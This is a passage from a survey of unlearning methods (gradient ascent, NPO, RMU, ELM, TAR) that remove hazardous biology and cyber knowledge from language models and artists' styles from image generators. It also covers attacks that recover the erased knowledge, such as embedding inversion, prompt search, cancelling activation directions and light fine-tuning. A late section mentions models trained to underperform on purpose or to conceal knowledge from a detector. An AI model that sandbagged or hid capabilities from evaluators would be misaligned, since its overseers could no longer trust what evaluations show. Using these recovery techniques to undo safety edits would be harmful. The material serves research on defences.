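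At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged anything they considered sensitive, two more reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and lawyers checked the set against American export controls. This process removed 122 biology questions from the public set. Li and colleagues kept them as a private test, and the language model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. That supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the private ones, though the result covers one model and one unlearning method.

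Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%, which is the chance score. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

Zephyr-7B's biology score of 63.7% would then mean that it knew about 52% of the answers. Luck matters little with 1,273 questions, since pure guessing would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't take a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

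### Running training backwards

A language model learns a text by making each next token more probable, so an obvious way to unlearn the text is to make those tokens less probable again. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent increases that loss on the forget set $F$, which is the same as minimising

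$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

This quantity has no minimum. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the logarithm as much as cutting the probability from 100% to 1%.

Gradient ascent also takes larger steps as unlearning proceeds. When a token has probability $p$, each training step changes its score in proportion to $1-p$. Ordinary training raises $p$, so this factor shrinks as the model learns, falling to 0.1 at $p = 0.9$. Gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the factor grows, reaching 0.999 at $p = 0.001$. The largest changes therefore come from text that the model has already stopped producing, and they alter weights that the model needs for other tasks.

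Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They worked with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them earlier, and researchers can fine-tune one copy on all 200 and another on all but those to be forgotten. The second copy serves as the never-trained model. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, the unlearned model came closest to the never-trained one at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse and eventually produced gibberish. Kumari and colleagues tried the same thing with images and also ended up with noise.

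The method also does less than its name suggests. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gradient ascent starts a new training path rather than retracing the original one, which leaves the model's underlying representations largely intact.

Adding other terms to the loss can prevent the collapse, but the results evidently depend as much on the model and settings as on the method. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random answers and a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. When Li and colleagues tried it on Zephyr-7B, the biology score fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. But when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used LLMU on Llama-3-8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the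 biology score fell from 70.5% to 29.9% and general knowledge fell by less than two points.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, replaces the bottomless loss with one that has a floor. It adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treat each example in the forget set as a rejected response and leave out the preferred one:

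$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen original model and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Once the new model almost never gives the response, the fraction is close to zero and so is the loss, since $\log 1 = 0$. Let $r$ be that fraction. The training step is then the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

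$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the response is a tenth as probable as before, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable, so examples that the model has already unlearned hardly change the model further. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent, which is why *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of that method.

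Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance gradient ascent moves the weights from their original values grows in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors convincingly while keeping most of its other abilities. The model gave a fluent wrong answer when asked about a forgotten author. However, TOFU has a complete forget set, which would be impossible to build for biological weapons.

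### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, doesn't train on the model's answers at all. Li and colleagues developed it alongside WMDP, and it works on the activations inside the network:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model and choose a fairly early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B.
2. Draw a random vector $u$ of length 1, and keep it fixed from then on.
3. Run hazardous text through the model being edited. For each token, measure the squared distance between the activations at the chosen layer and $c\,u$, where $c$ sets how long the vector should be.
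4. Run harmless text through both models, and measure how far the edited model's activations have moved from the frozen copy's.
5. Add the two losses, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

In symbols, with $h_\theta(t)$ for the edited model's activations at token $t$ and $h_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the original's,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2$$

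where $F$ is the hazardous text, $R$ is the harmless text and $\alpha$ is the weight on preserving behaviour. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, a hazardous token produced $(1, -1)$, and $u$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$. The target would be $6.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.9, 5.2)$, and the first loss would be $2.9^2 + 6.2^2$, or about 47. If both numbers for a harmless token had drifted by 0.1, the squared distance in the second loss would be only 0.02, but multiplying it by the weight of 1,200 gives 24, so even a slight change on harmless text adds substantially to the total loss.

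On hazardous text, the layers after the chosen one receive unusually large activations that point in a meaningless direction, and can make little use of them. The size seems to matter most. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* presented an earlier version of the method, called CUT, which steered activations towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because it enlarged the activations, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one.

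RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues applied it to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The table gives percentage scores before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
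| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Corrected with the guessing formula, Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from about 52% to about 8%. Its MMLU average, which measures general knowledge, fell by only one point, but some subjects lost much more. Its score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level, and its computer security score dropped from 65% to 45%. College biology lost only five points. So RMU removed ordinary virology that a medical student would need, along with the hazardous kind.

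Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the edited model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. They concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it edits only three layers.

### Methods that crossed from one field to the other

Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had worked on Erased Stable Diffusion, later adapted its main idea for language models. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, call the result ELM, for Erasure of Language Memory. ESD makes a picture rarer the better the artist's name fits it. ELM does the same with text, using the model's own judgement of whether an expert or a novice wrote it:

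$$P_{\text{new}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

$P(X)$ is the original model's probability for the text $X$. The prompt $c_-$ is something like "As an expert in bioweapons:", $c_+$ is the same prompt with "novice" instead of "expert", and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. The first word's probability is 0.8 after the expert prompt but only 0.2 after the novice prompt. With $\eta = 1$, the first word gets $0.5 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.125$ and the second gets $0.5 \times 0.8/0.2 = 2$. Scaled to add up to 1, these become about 6% and 94%, so the edited model should nearly always produce the second word, which is the likelier one after the novice prompt.

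The connection with ESD is exact. If the novice prompt is left blank, $P(X \mid c_+)$ is just $P(X)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(X) = \log P(X) - \eta\,\big(\log P(X \mid c_-) - \log P(X)\big) + \text{constant}$$

which has the same form as ESD's rule for noise predictions. The novice prompt adds something that ESD lacks, a description of what the model should do instead, much as "painting" does for "Van Gogh painting" in Kumari and colleagues' method.

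Gandikota and colleagues train a LoRA add-on in the early layers to match these probabilities on hazardous passages and the original model's on other text. When they replaced the expert-novice target with a random one, Zephyr-7B's biology score fell only to 57.9%, compared with 29.7% for the full method, so the contrast between the prompts contributes substantially to the unlearning. ELM also worked on larger models, lowering Llama-3-70B's biology score from 82.4% to 33.7%.

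On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU were about equally good at removing biology knowledge, but the model edited with ELM wrote more fluently when asked about it. Its answers could still be nonsensical. When asked how a difference between two families of virus affects vaccine development, it began, "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant." On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered the biology score to 32.2% and RMU lowered it to 46.2%, but Tamirisa and colleagues got RMU down to 31.2% on the same model, so much of the gap may come from how each team tuned RMU.

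RMU, which steers a language model's activations towards random directions, has also inspired work on image models. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits RMU as its inspiration and applies the idea to CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

A direct copy of RMU did badly. Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as style to CLIP's first block of layers, so Lee and colleagues scrambled the activations there. On prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the share of nude pictures fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but a score for how well ordinary pictures match their prompts also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. The first block seems to handle basic features that many concepts share. Their solution was to measure the loss at the last block, where the encoder has assembled those features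 into complete concepts, while still changing only the weights of the first:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t^{\text{last}} - c\,\hat{r}_t \rVert^2$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in a prompt that contains the target, $h_t^{\text{last}}$ is the last block's output for token $t$, and $\hat{r}_t$ is a random vector of length 1. Unlike RMU, the method draws new random vectors for each training prompt and needs no retain set.

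A second version replaces the random vectors with the encoder's output for a broader term, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". On a benchmark with 60 painting styles, the random version erased the target style in 95.5% of cases and kept 89.3% of the other styles. The broader-term version erased 96.2% and kept 92.7%. ESD erased slightly more, 98.6%, but kept only 81% of the other styles. Random vectors are less of a drawback in a language model, where nonsense about pathogens is acceptable, than in an image generator, where the user still wants a picture of olive trees.

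Because the edit changes only the text encoder, Lee and colleagues could put the altered encoder into FLUX without further training. On one set of adversarial prompts, this reduced the share of nude pictures from 88% to 38%. Anyone with the weights can undo the edit by putting the old encoder back. Stability AI's change of text encoder seems to have had a similar effect on Greg Rutkowski's name by accident.

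### Training against the attacker

In their survey, Shankar and colleagues ask only that a model stop reproducing copyrighted text, but for hazardous knowledge they ask that it be equivalent to a model that never trained on the forget set. None of the methods they reviewed achieves that equivalence. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, found that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge it had removed.

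Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make such fine-tuning fail. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts with a model that has already gone through some form of unlearning. It then repeats a cycle 750 times. The program copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, as a real attacker might. It measures how much the attacked copy has recovered, then changes the weights of the original so that the next attack will recover less:

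$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's behaviour and activations on harmless text close to what they were, and each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts. Calculating the exact effect of a change to the original weights after 64 steps of training would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It works out which change would improve the attacked copy and makes that change to the original.

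The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss high, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, so that the attacked copy would spread its predictions evenly over many tokens. This eventually held the attacker back through all 64 steps.

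They then tested Llama-3-8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With RMU, the biology score rose from 31.2% before the attacks to an average of 64.9% after them, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. With TAR, it rose from 28.1% to 35.2%. However, TAR lowered the model's score on the rest of MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was also less reliable against attacks that differed from those in its training, including some that used LoRA-style add-ons.

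Image researchers arrived at a similar method within a few months. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during unlearning, on top of an existing eraser such as ESD or UCE. The similarity seems to come more from a shared source, meta-learning, than from one team borrowing from the other. Meta-learning is a way to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task quickly, and both teams reversed the aim so that the model learns the forbidden task slowly.

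Gao and colleagues add a booby trap. Let $\theta'$ be the weights after the simulated attack and $\mathcal{L}$ the usual error in predicting noise. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = -\mathcal{L}(\theta'; F) - \zeta\,\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta'; R) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; R)\big]$$

The first term keeps the attacked model bad at the target. The second term, with weight $\zeta$, rewards the model for getting worse at related harmless concepts during the attack. Fine-tuning the model to draw nudes should therefore leave it unable to draw people properly.

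In their test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD reduced the share of nude pictures from 97% to 6%. Fine-tuning on nude pictures brought it back to 23% after 50 steps and 54% after 300. Adding meta-unlearning delayed the recovery but didn't prevent it. The share started at zero and reached 4% after 50 steps and 38% after 300. This may be partly because the first term in their loss is the kind that Tamirisa and colleagues found to work only early in an attack. TAR's remedy, raising the entropy of the model's predictions, has no direct equivalent here because a diffusion model predicts a single value for the noise at each point rather than a spread of probabilities.

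For artists' styles, Gao and colleagues show sample pictures instead of scores. They erased the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and then fine-tuned the model on each style for 100 steps. The styles returned after ordinary ESD but not after meta-unlearning. The nudity results changed with longer attacks, so 100 steps is a short test, and a hobbyist who wants a style back could easily run more.

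### What a name makes possible

Much of the machinery, then, works in both fields. The larger difference is in what a developer has to supply before starting.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the model should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | The artist's name | Steer away from the style |
| UCE | The name, an anchor and a list of names to protect | Treat the name like the anchor |
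| High-Level Representation Misdirection | Prompts containing the name | Treat the name as noise or as a broader term |
| NPO | Examples of unwanted responses | Give some other response |
| RMU | Hazardous text and harmless text | Treat hazardous text as noise |
| ELM | Hazardous and harmless text, with an expert and a novice prompt | Write like the novice |

Methods for removing an artist's style can make use of the artist's name. ESD can prompt the unedited model with a name such as Van Gogh's to generate as many training images as it needs. The name also enters Stable Diffusion at a known place, which UCE edits directly. A language model has no separate place where the prompt enters, because the same layers process the question, the answer, and everything else the model reads and writes.

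Hazardous knowledge has no single name either. Someone could ask about growing a virus, evading the screening of DNA orders or spreading an aerosol without using the word "weapon". ELM's prompts name a subject, but they only help the model evaluate passages that someone still has to find.

Li and colleagues' biology forget set contained the research papers that the WMDP questions came from. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for phrases such as "firewall bypass". They then had another language model rate each result from 0 to 10 for how much practical detail on hacking it contained and kept those that scored at least 9, so the target depended on the searches and ratings.

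Knowledge can be hard to remove from a language model even when it is tied to names. Gandikota and colleagues also tried to erase the world of Harry Potter, which has plenty of names, and they still trained on 3,000 passages from the novels. The model's score on a four-choice Harry Potter quiz fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. With RMU, the score fell only to 51%, though Gandikota and colleagues caution that a more thorough search for settings might have improved that result.

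Names also help protect what should stay. Someone erasing Van Gogh with UCE can put Monet on the protected list. For virology, the equivalent would be a retain set of legitimate biology. Li and colleagues collected one from general biology papers, excluding the hazardous topics, but used Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. Papers too close to the hazardous ones risked teaching the model the same material again.

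## Recovering the target without changing the weights

Typing "Van Gogh" into a model edited with ESD no longer produces his style, but other inputs might. To find out whether the style is still in the weights, researchers keep the weights fixed and search for inputs that bring it back. They test language models for hazardous knowledge in much the same way. Most of these searches need a copy of the model, which makes open-weight models the easiest to attack, but some produce text that anyone could type.

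### A new word for an erased style

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Minh Pham and colleagues at New York University attacked the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Their attack, Concept Inversion, adapts textual inversion, a technique for teaching an image generator a new word from a few pictures. The attacker puts a made-up word into a prompt such as "A painting in the style of" and searches for the embedding that makes the model best at removing noise from real examples:

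$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(c_v)) \rVert^2$$

The model minimised this error in its original training, but here the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the search changes only $v$, the embedding of the made-up word in the prompt $c_v$. To recover a style, Pham and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on one GPU, using six pictures from Google Images.

Plain textual inversion worked against the five methods that edit weights, but not against negative prompting, which steers each picture away from the artist's name during generation. Negative prompting replaces the prediction without a prompt, the starting point for classifier-free guidance, with the prediction for the name. The attackers therefore searched for an embedding strong enough to offset this change. Suppose, as in the ESD example, that the model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van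 Gogh", which a guidance scale of 7 turns into 2.3. Negative prompting starts from 0.5, so the made-up word has to produce a stronger prediction than the name does, about 0.757, because $0.5 + 7 \times 0.257$ is also about 2.3.

Fifty people then judged the results for several artists' styles, giving 96 ratings each. Each time, they saw five real works and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the styles matched. The erased models' pictures averaged 1.31 when the prompt contained the artist's name. With the made-up word, they averaged 3.85 in the published paper, which concentrates on four of the methods, and 3.7 in another version that reports all seven. The recovered pictures scored higher than those from the unedited model, probably because the made-up word came from the artist's actual works, while the name depends on what the model had learned to associate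 with it.

Pham and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object and two faces, Brad Pitt's and Angelina Jolie's. On average, classifiers recognised the right object in 77.9% of the unedited model's pictures and the right face in 90.9%. The table gives the corresponding averages for the erased models.

| Method | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after inversion | Faces, after erasure | Faces, after inversion |
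|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompting | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Recovery varied widely around the averages. With ESD, parachutes came back almost completely, at 94.2%, but golf balls reached only 28.6%. Forget-Me-Not's model never drew a recognisable church again. Pham and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". They also found that the most resistant models often drew badly on unrelated prompts. In those cases, some of the resistance was due to general damage to the model.

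### Had the model kept it, or learned it again?

Textual inversion lets users add their own concepts, so the six paintings could have taught the model Van Gogh's style again. If so, the attack would work equally well on a model never trained on his work, and its success would not show what ESD had left behind.

Pham and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they ran textual inversion on four film characters with the unedited Stable Diffusion. As a guide to the model's training data, they searched the image collection LAION-5B and found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spiderman 2099, who first appeared in a film that came out after the collection. Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. Second, they trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one without zeros. Inversion was worse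 at producing a zero from the model trained without them.

The checks make it likely that much of what Concept Inversion recovers was already in the weights. But the evidence is sample pictures without scores, and inversion worked less well for unfamiliar concepts but did not fail outright. None of the test cases was a painter. A model trained without Van Gogh's paintings would still have been trained on work by many of his contemporaries and imitators, and Dai and Gifford's work on redundancy suggests that the model might combine what it learned from them into something close to his style when prompted with a made-up word. To settle the question for a style, someone would have to run the attack on a model trained without that artist's work.

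The made-up words learned on the erased models also produced Van Gogh's style in the original Stable Diffusion, which is easier to explain if erasure never removed the style. The original model evidently had several embeddings that produced it, and erasure blocked the one for his name but left others usable. Pham and colleagues call this input filtering. In their terms, the methods lower $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of a picture $x$ given a prompt $y$, for only a few prompts, whereas removing the style would mean lowering $P(x)$, the overall probability of the picture.

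### Searching for text

Concept Inversion feeds an embedding straight into the model, which a website that accepts only typed prompts wouldn't allow. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, searched for ordinary text instead. Their program, RECORD, looks for a prompt $y$ that makes the edited model behave as the original did when given the target prompt $c$:

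$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, \tau(c)) \rVert^2$$

As before, $\theta$ is the edited model and $\theta^*$ the original. RECORD starts with a prompt of 64 random tokens and works on one position at a time. It estimates which tokens in the vocabulary would reduce the difference most, tries the 64 best, and keeps a replacement only if it actually reduces the difference. It goes through the whole prompt 20 times.

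Ordinary prompts for a Van Gogh produced his style in 3.4% of the ESD model's pictures, while RECORD's prompts produced it in 64%. The rate rose from 32.2% to 94% for Ablating Concepts and from 52.8% to 97.6% for UCE. AdvUnlearn, a later method that trains the text encoder to withstand hostile prompts, did better, but its rate still rose from 0.8% to 33%. RECORD's search did not always work, and its prompts produced nudity less often than ordinary prompts did against EraseDiff, another erasure method.

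The search needs both models' weights, but the resulting prompt is plain text and would work for anyone with access to the edited model. Blocking such prompts one by one looks hopeless, because when Beerens and colleagues searched the embedding space from many random starting points, they found an embedding near each one that recovered the target.

### Choosing the starting noise

A diffusion model also needs an array of random noise to start from. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, left the prompt as it was and changed the noise. Their attack is called IVO, for initial latent variable optimization. It takes a picture of the target, such as a Van Gogh painting, and runs the original model's generation process backwards to find a starting noise that would lead to that picture. Then it adjusts the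 noise to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IVO}} = \lVert \tilde{p}_c - p_c \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{p}_c - p_\varnothing \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{p}_c$ is the edited model's prediction for the target prompt, $p_c$ is the original model's, and $p_\varnothing$ is what the original predicts from the unadjusted noise with no prompt. The first term pulls the edited model back towards its old behaviour. The second keeps the picture close to what the noise already suggests.

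IVO succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight earlier erasers tested, with rates ranging from 57.5% against AdvUnlearn to 97.3% against AEGIS. It succeeded 94.2% of the time against ESD and 86.5% against UCE. Its success rate was 43.5% against CeFlune, an eraser that Li, Liu and colleagues designed themselves. These figures are averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, so the rates for a style alone may differ.

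The attack also gets 30 tries at each prompt. It makes six images from each of five reference pictures and succeeds if a detector finds the target in any of the 30 images. If every image had an independent 10% chance of showing the target, at least one of 30 would show it 96% of the time. In a separate test against ESD, replacing the reference-based noise with random noise cut the success rate from 95.4% to 60.8%. The finished images also somewhat resemble the reference pictures. Part of the target therefore seems to come from the reference-based noise, so IVO gives weaker evidence than Concept Inversion about what is in the weights.

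Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. UnlearnDiffAtk, an older prompt search, recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in only 5.4% of pictures in Beerens and colleagues' test, but Li, Liu and colleagues report an average of 58.1% for it against ESD. The two teams used different targets and settings, and they also judged styles differently. Beerens and colleagues counted a picture only if their classifier ranked Van Gogh first among the painters on its list, while Li, Liu and colleagues counted it if he ranked in the top ten.

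Anyone who has the original Stable Diffusion can use it to generate images in Van Gogh's style, so IVO is more useful for testing an erasure method than for getting pictures. The same is true of several attacks on language models.

### Cancelling the noise in a language model

RMU pushes a language model's activations on hazardous text towards a large random vector. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, call this vector "junk" and found that the activations suddenly grow at the layer where it takes effect. RMU edits only three layers, so the others should still hold what they held before, and removing the junk might restore the answers.

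Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this and several other ways to recover hazardous knowledge. By their standard, unlearning fails if anyone can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on material that has almost nothing to do with the target. They applied RMU and NPO to Zephyr-7B and compared the results with a version of the model trained only to refuse hazardous questions, using a common safety training method called DPO. The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions. The unprotected model scored 64.4%, and guessing would give about 25%.

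| Recovery attempt | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Text placed before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Cancelling a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Cancelling a separate direction in each layer's activations undid RMU completely without affecting general knowledge. The separate directions mattered, since Arditi and Chughtai's simpler version used one direction for the whole network and reached only 54.2%.

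The sceptic's objection to Concept Inversion, that the six example paintings could have taught the model Van Gogh's style, is much weaker for the RMU model. Cancelling a direction adds no knowledge of biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge for nearly all of the 440 or so correct answers it gained on the 1,273 questions.

Fine-tuning does change the weights, but Łucki and colleagues used it to test whether the hazardous knowledge was still in the models. Their ten examples came from the retain set, which leaves out the hazardous topics. Ten such texts can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, though hazardous text could. With 1,000 examples, all three models fully recovered the hazardous knowledge.

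RMU did worse than plain refusal training against every recovery method tested. NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearns more deeply. However, NPO also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points, compared with one for RMU, so it may have removed more knowledge of every kind.

These methods may be of limited help to an attacker. When Łucki and colleagues placed the recovered text before questions and let the RMU model answer freely, the model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Their method for cancelling directions normally compares the unlearned model with the original, and an attacker who had the original could use it directly. The results are mainly a problem for a developer who wants to release only the unlearned version and say that the knowledge is gone.

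RMU is an easy case because its junk is so conspicuous, but other unlearning methods share the weakness. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* extends the TOFU questions about invented authors to five languages. Unlearning mostly affected the later layers, where the model puts what it has worked out into a particular language, and left the earlier layers that the languages share largely intact. Adjusting the activations along a single direction reversed much of the unlearning.

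### Asking again

Users of a hosted language model can't access its activations, but they can rephrase a question. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested simple changes of wording on eight unlearning methods and three model families, and found that some of the supposedly removed knowledge could still be recovered.

Users can also ask the same thing many times. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that nearly always withholds an answer may give it occasionally. *Leak@k* (2025) tests unlearning in this way, with repeated samples instead of one. If an answer comes out with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ tries is

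$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a $p = 2\%$ chance of recovering the target, $k = 100$ independent attempts have an 87% chance of recovering it at least once. Repetition is more useful for recovering a style than for recovering hazardous knowledge, because anyone who generates 100 pictures can see which ones look like Rutkowski's work. With 100 different answers to a technical question, the user still has to know which is right, so repeated sampling helps an expert more than a novice.

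### Refusing, hiding and not knowing

A model can score 25% on WMDP because it doesn't know the answers, because it is avoiding them, or because noise prevents it from using what it knows. The questions have four options and no way to decline, so all three cases look like guessing.

*Leak@k* adds a fifth option to each question, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it for 12.4% of the biology questions, the RMU model for 62.5% and the NPO model for 94.2%. The paper takes this as evidence that NPO removes the knowledge, but a model that had only learned to avoid certain answers would also choose the apology, even if it retained the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues trained a separate NPO model, whose accuracy rose from 29.5% to 52.7% after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples, so at least that model had retained much of the knowledge.

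*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it out without changing the weights. If no such trigger works, the capability counts as erased, even if light fine-tuning could restore it. The paper then tests models with a readout designed to detect concealed knowledge. The readout still detected the knowledge in models that had been instructed to deceive or had learned to underperform on purpose. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the readout's score fell to the level for things the model had never known, and the paper classes both methods as erasure.

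That classification is hard to reconcile with Łucki and colleagues' results. They raised RMU's score from 29.9% to 53.9% just by adding text to the prompt, which is concealment by the paper's own definition. The disagreement probably arises because Łucki and colleagues searched harder. They designed their search specifically to defeat unlearning, and earlier searches of the same type had failed against RMU.

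A readout can also score low when the model still has the knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the intermediate layers of a model unlearned with RMU, they got at most 31.8%, but the same model scored 64.7% once they cancelled the junk RMU adds to its activations. A readout can therefore distinguish a model that is pretending not to know from one that has gone through unlearning, but a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden from the readout.

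### Putting the target in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even if a developer removed all the targeted knowledge from a capable language model, the model could still use that knowledge if a user supplied it in a prompt. Researchers call learning from a prompt in-context learning, and Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call bringing removed knowledge back this way ununlearning.

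Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and that a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer completely removes its knowledge of tigers. A user then explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again because it still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean. Removing "striped" would prevent this but would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

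A model that had never trained on tigers would have the same weakness, and so would one that passed every test of exact unlearning, which only guarantees a match with the never-trained model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter prompts and answers as well. They admit that filters are limited because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. Even a refusal can help an attacker by confirming which of several recipes is the dangerous one.

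How serious this is depends on how much information the user has to supply. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would have to find the missing expert knowledge and recognise that it was the right material, which a novice may be unable to do. But a model with a good general grasp of biology could still explain a difficult paper to someone who had found it, or connect it with others. Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples and ran no experiments. Researchers have since tested the idea by giving the missing facts to models trained on filtered data.

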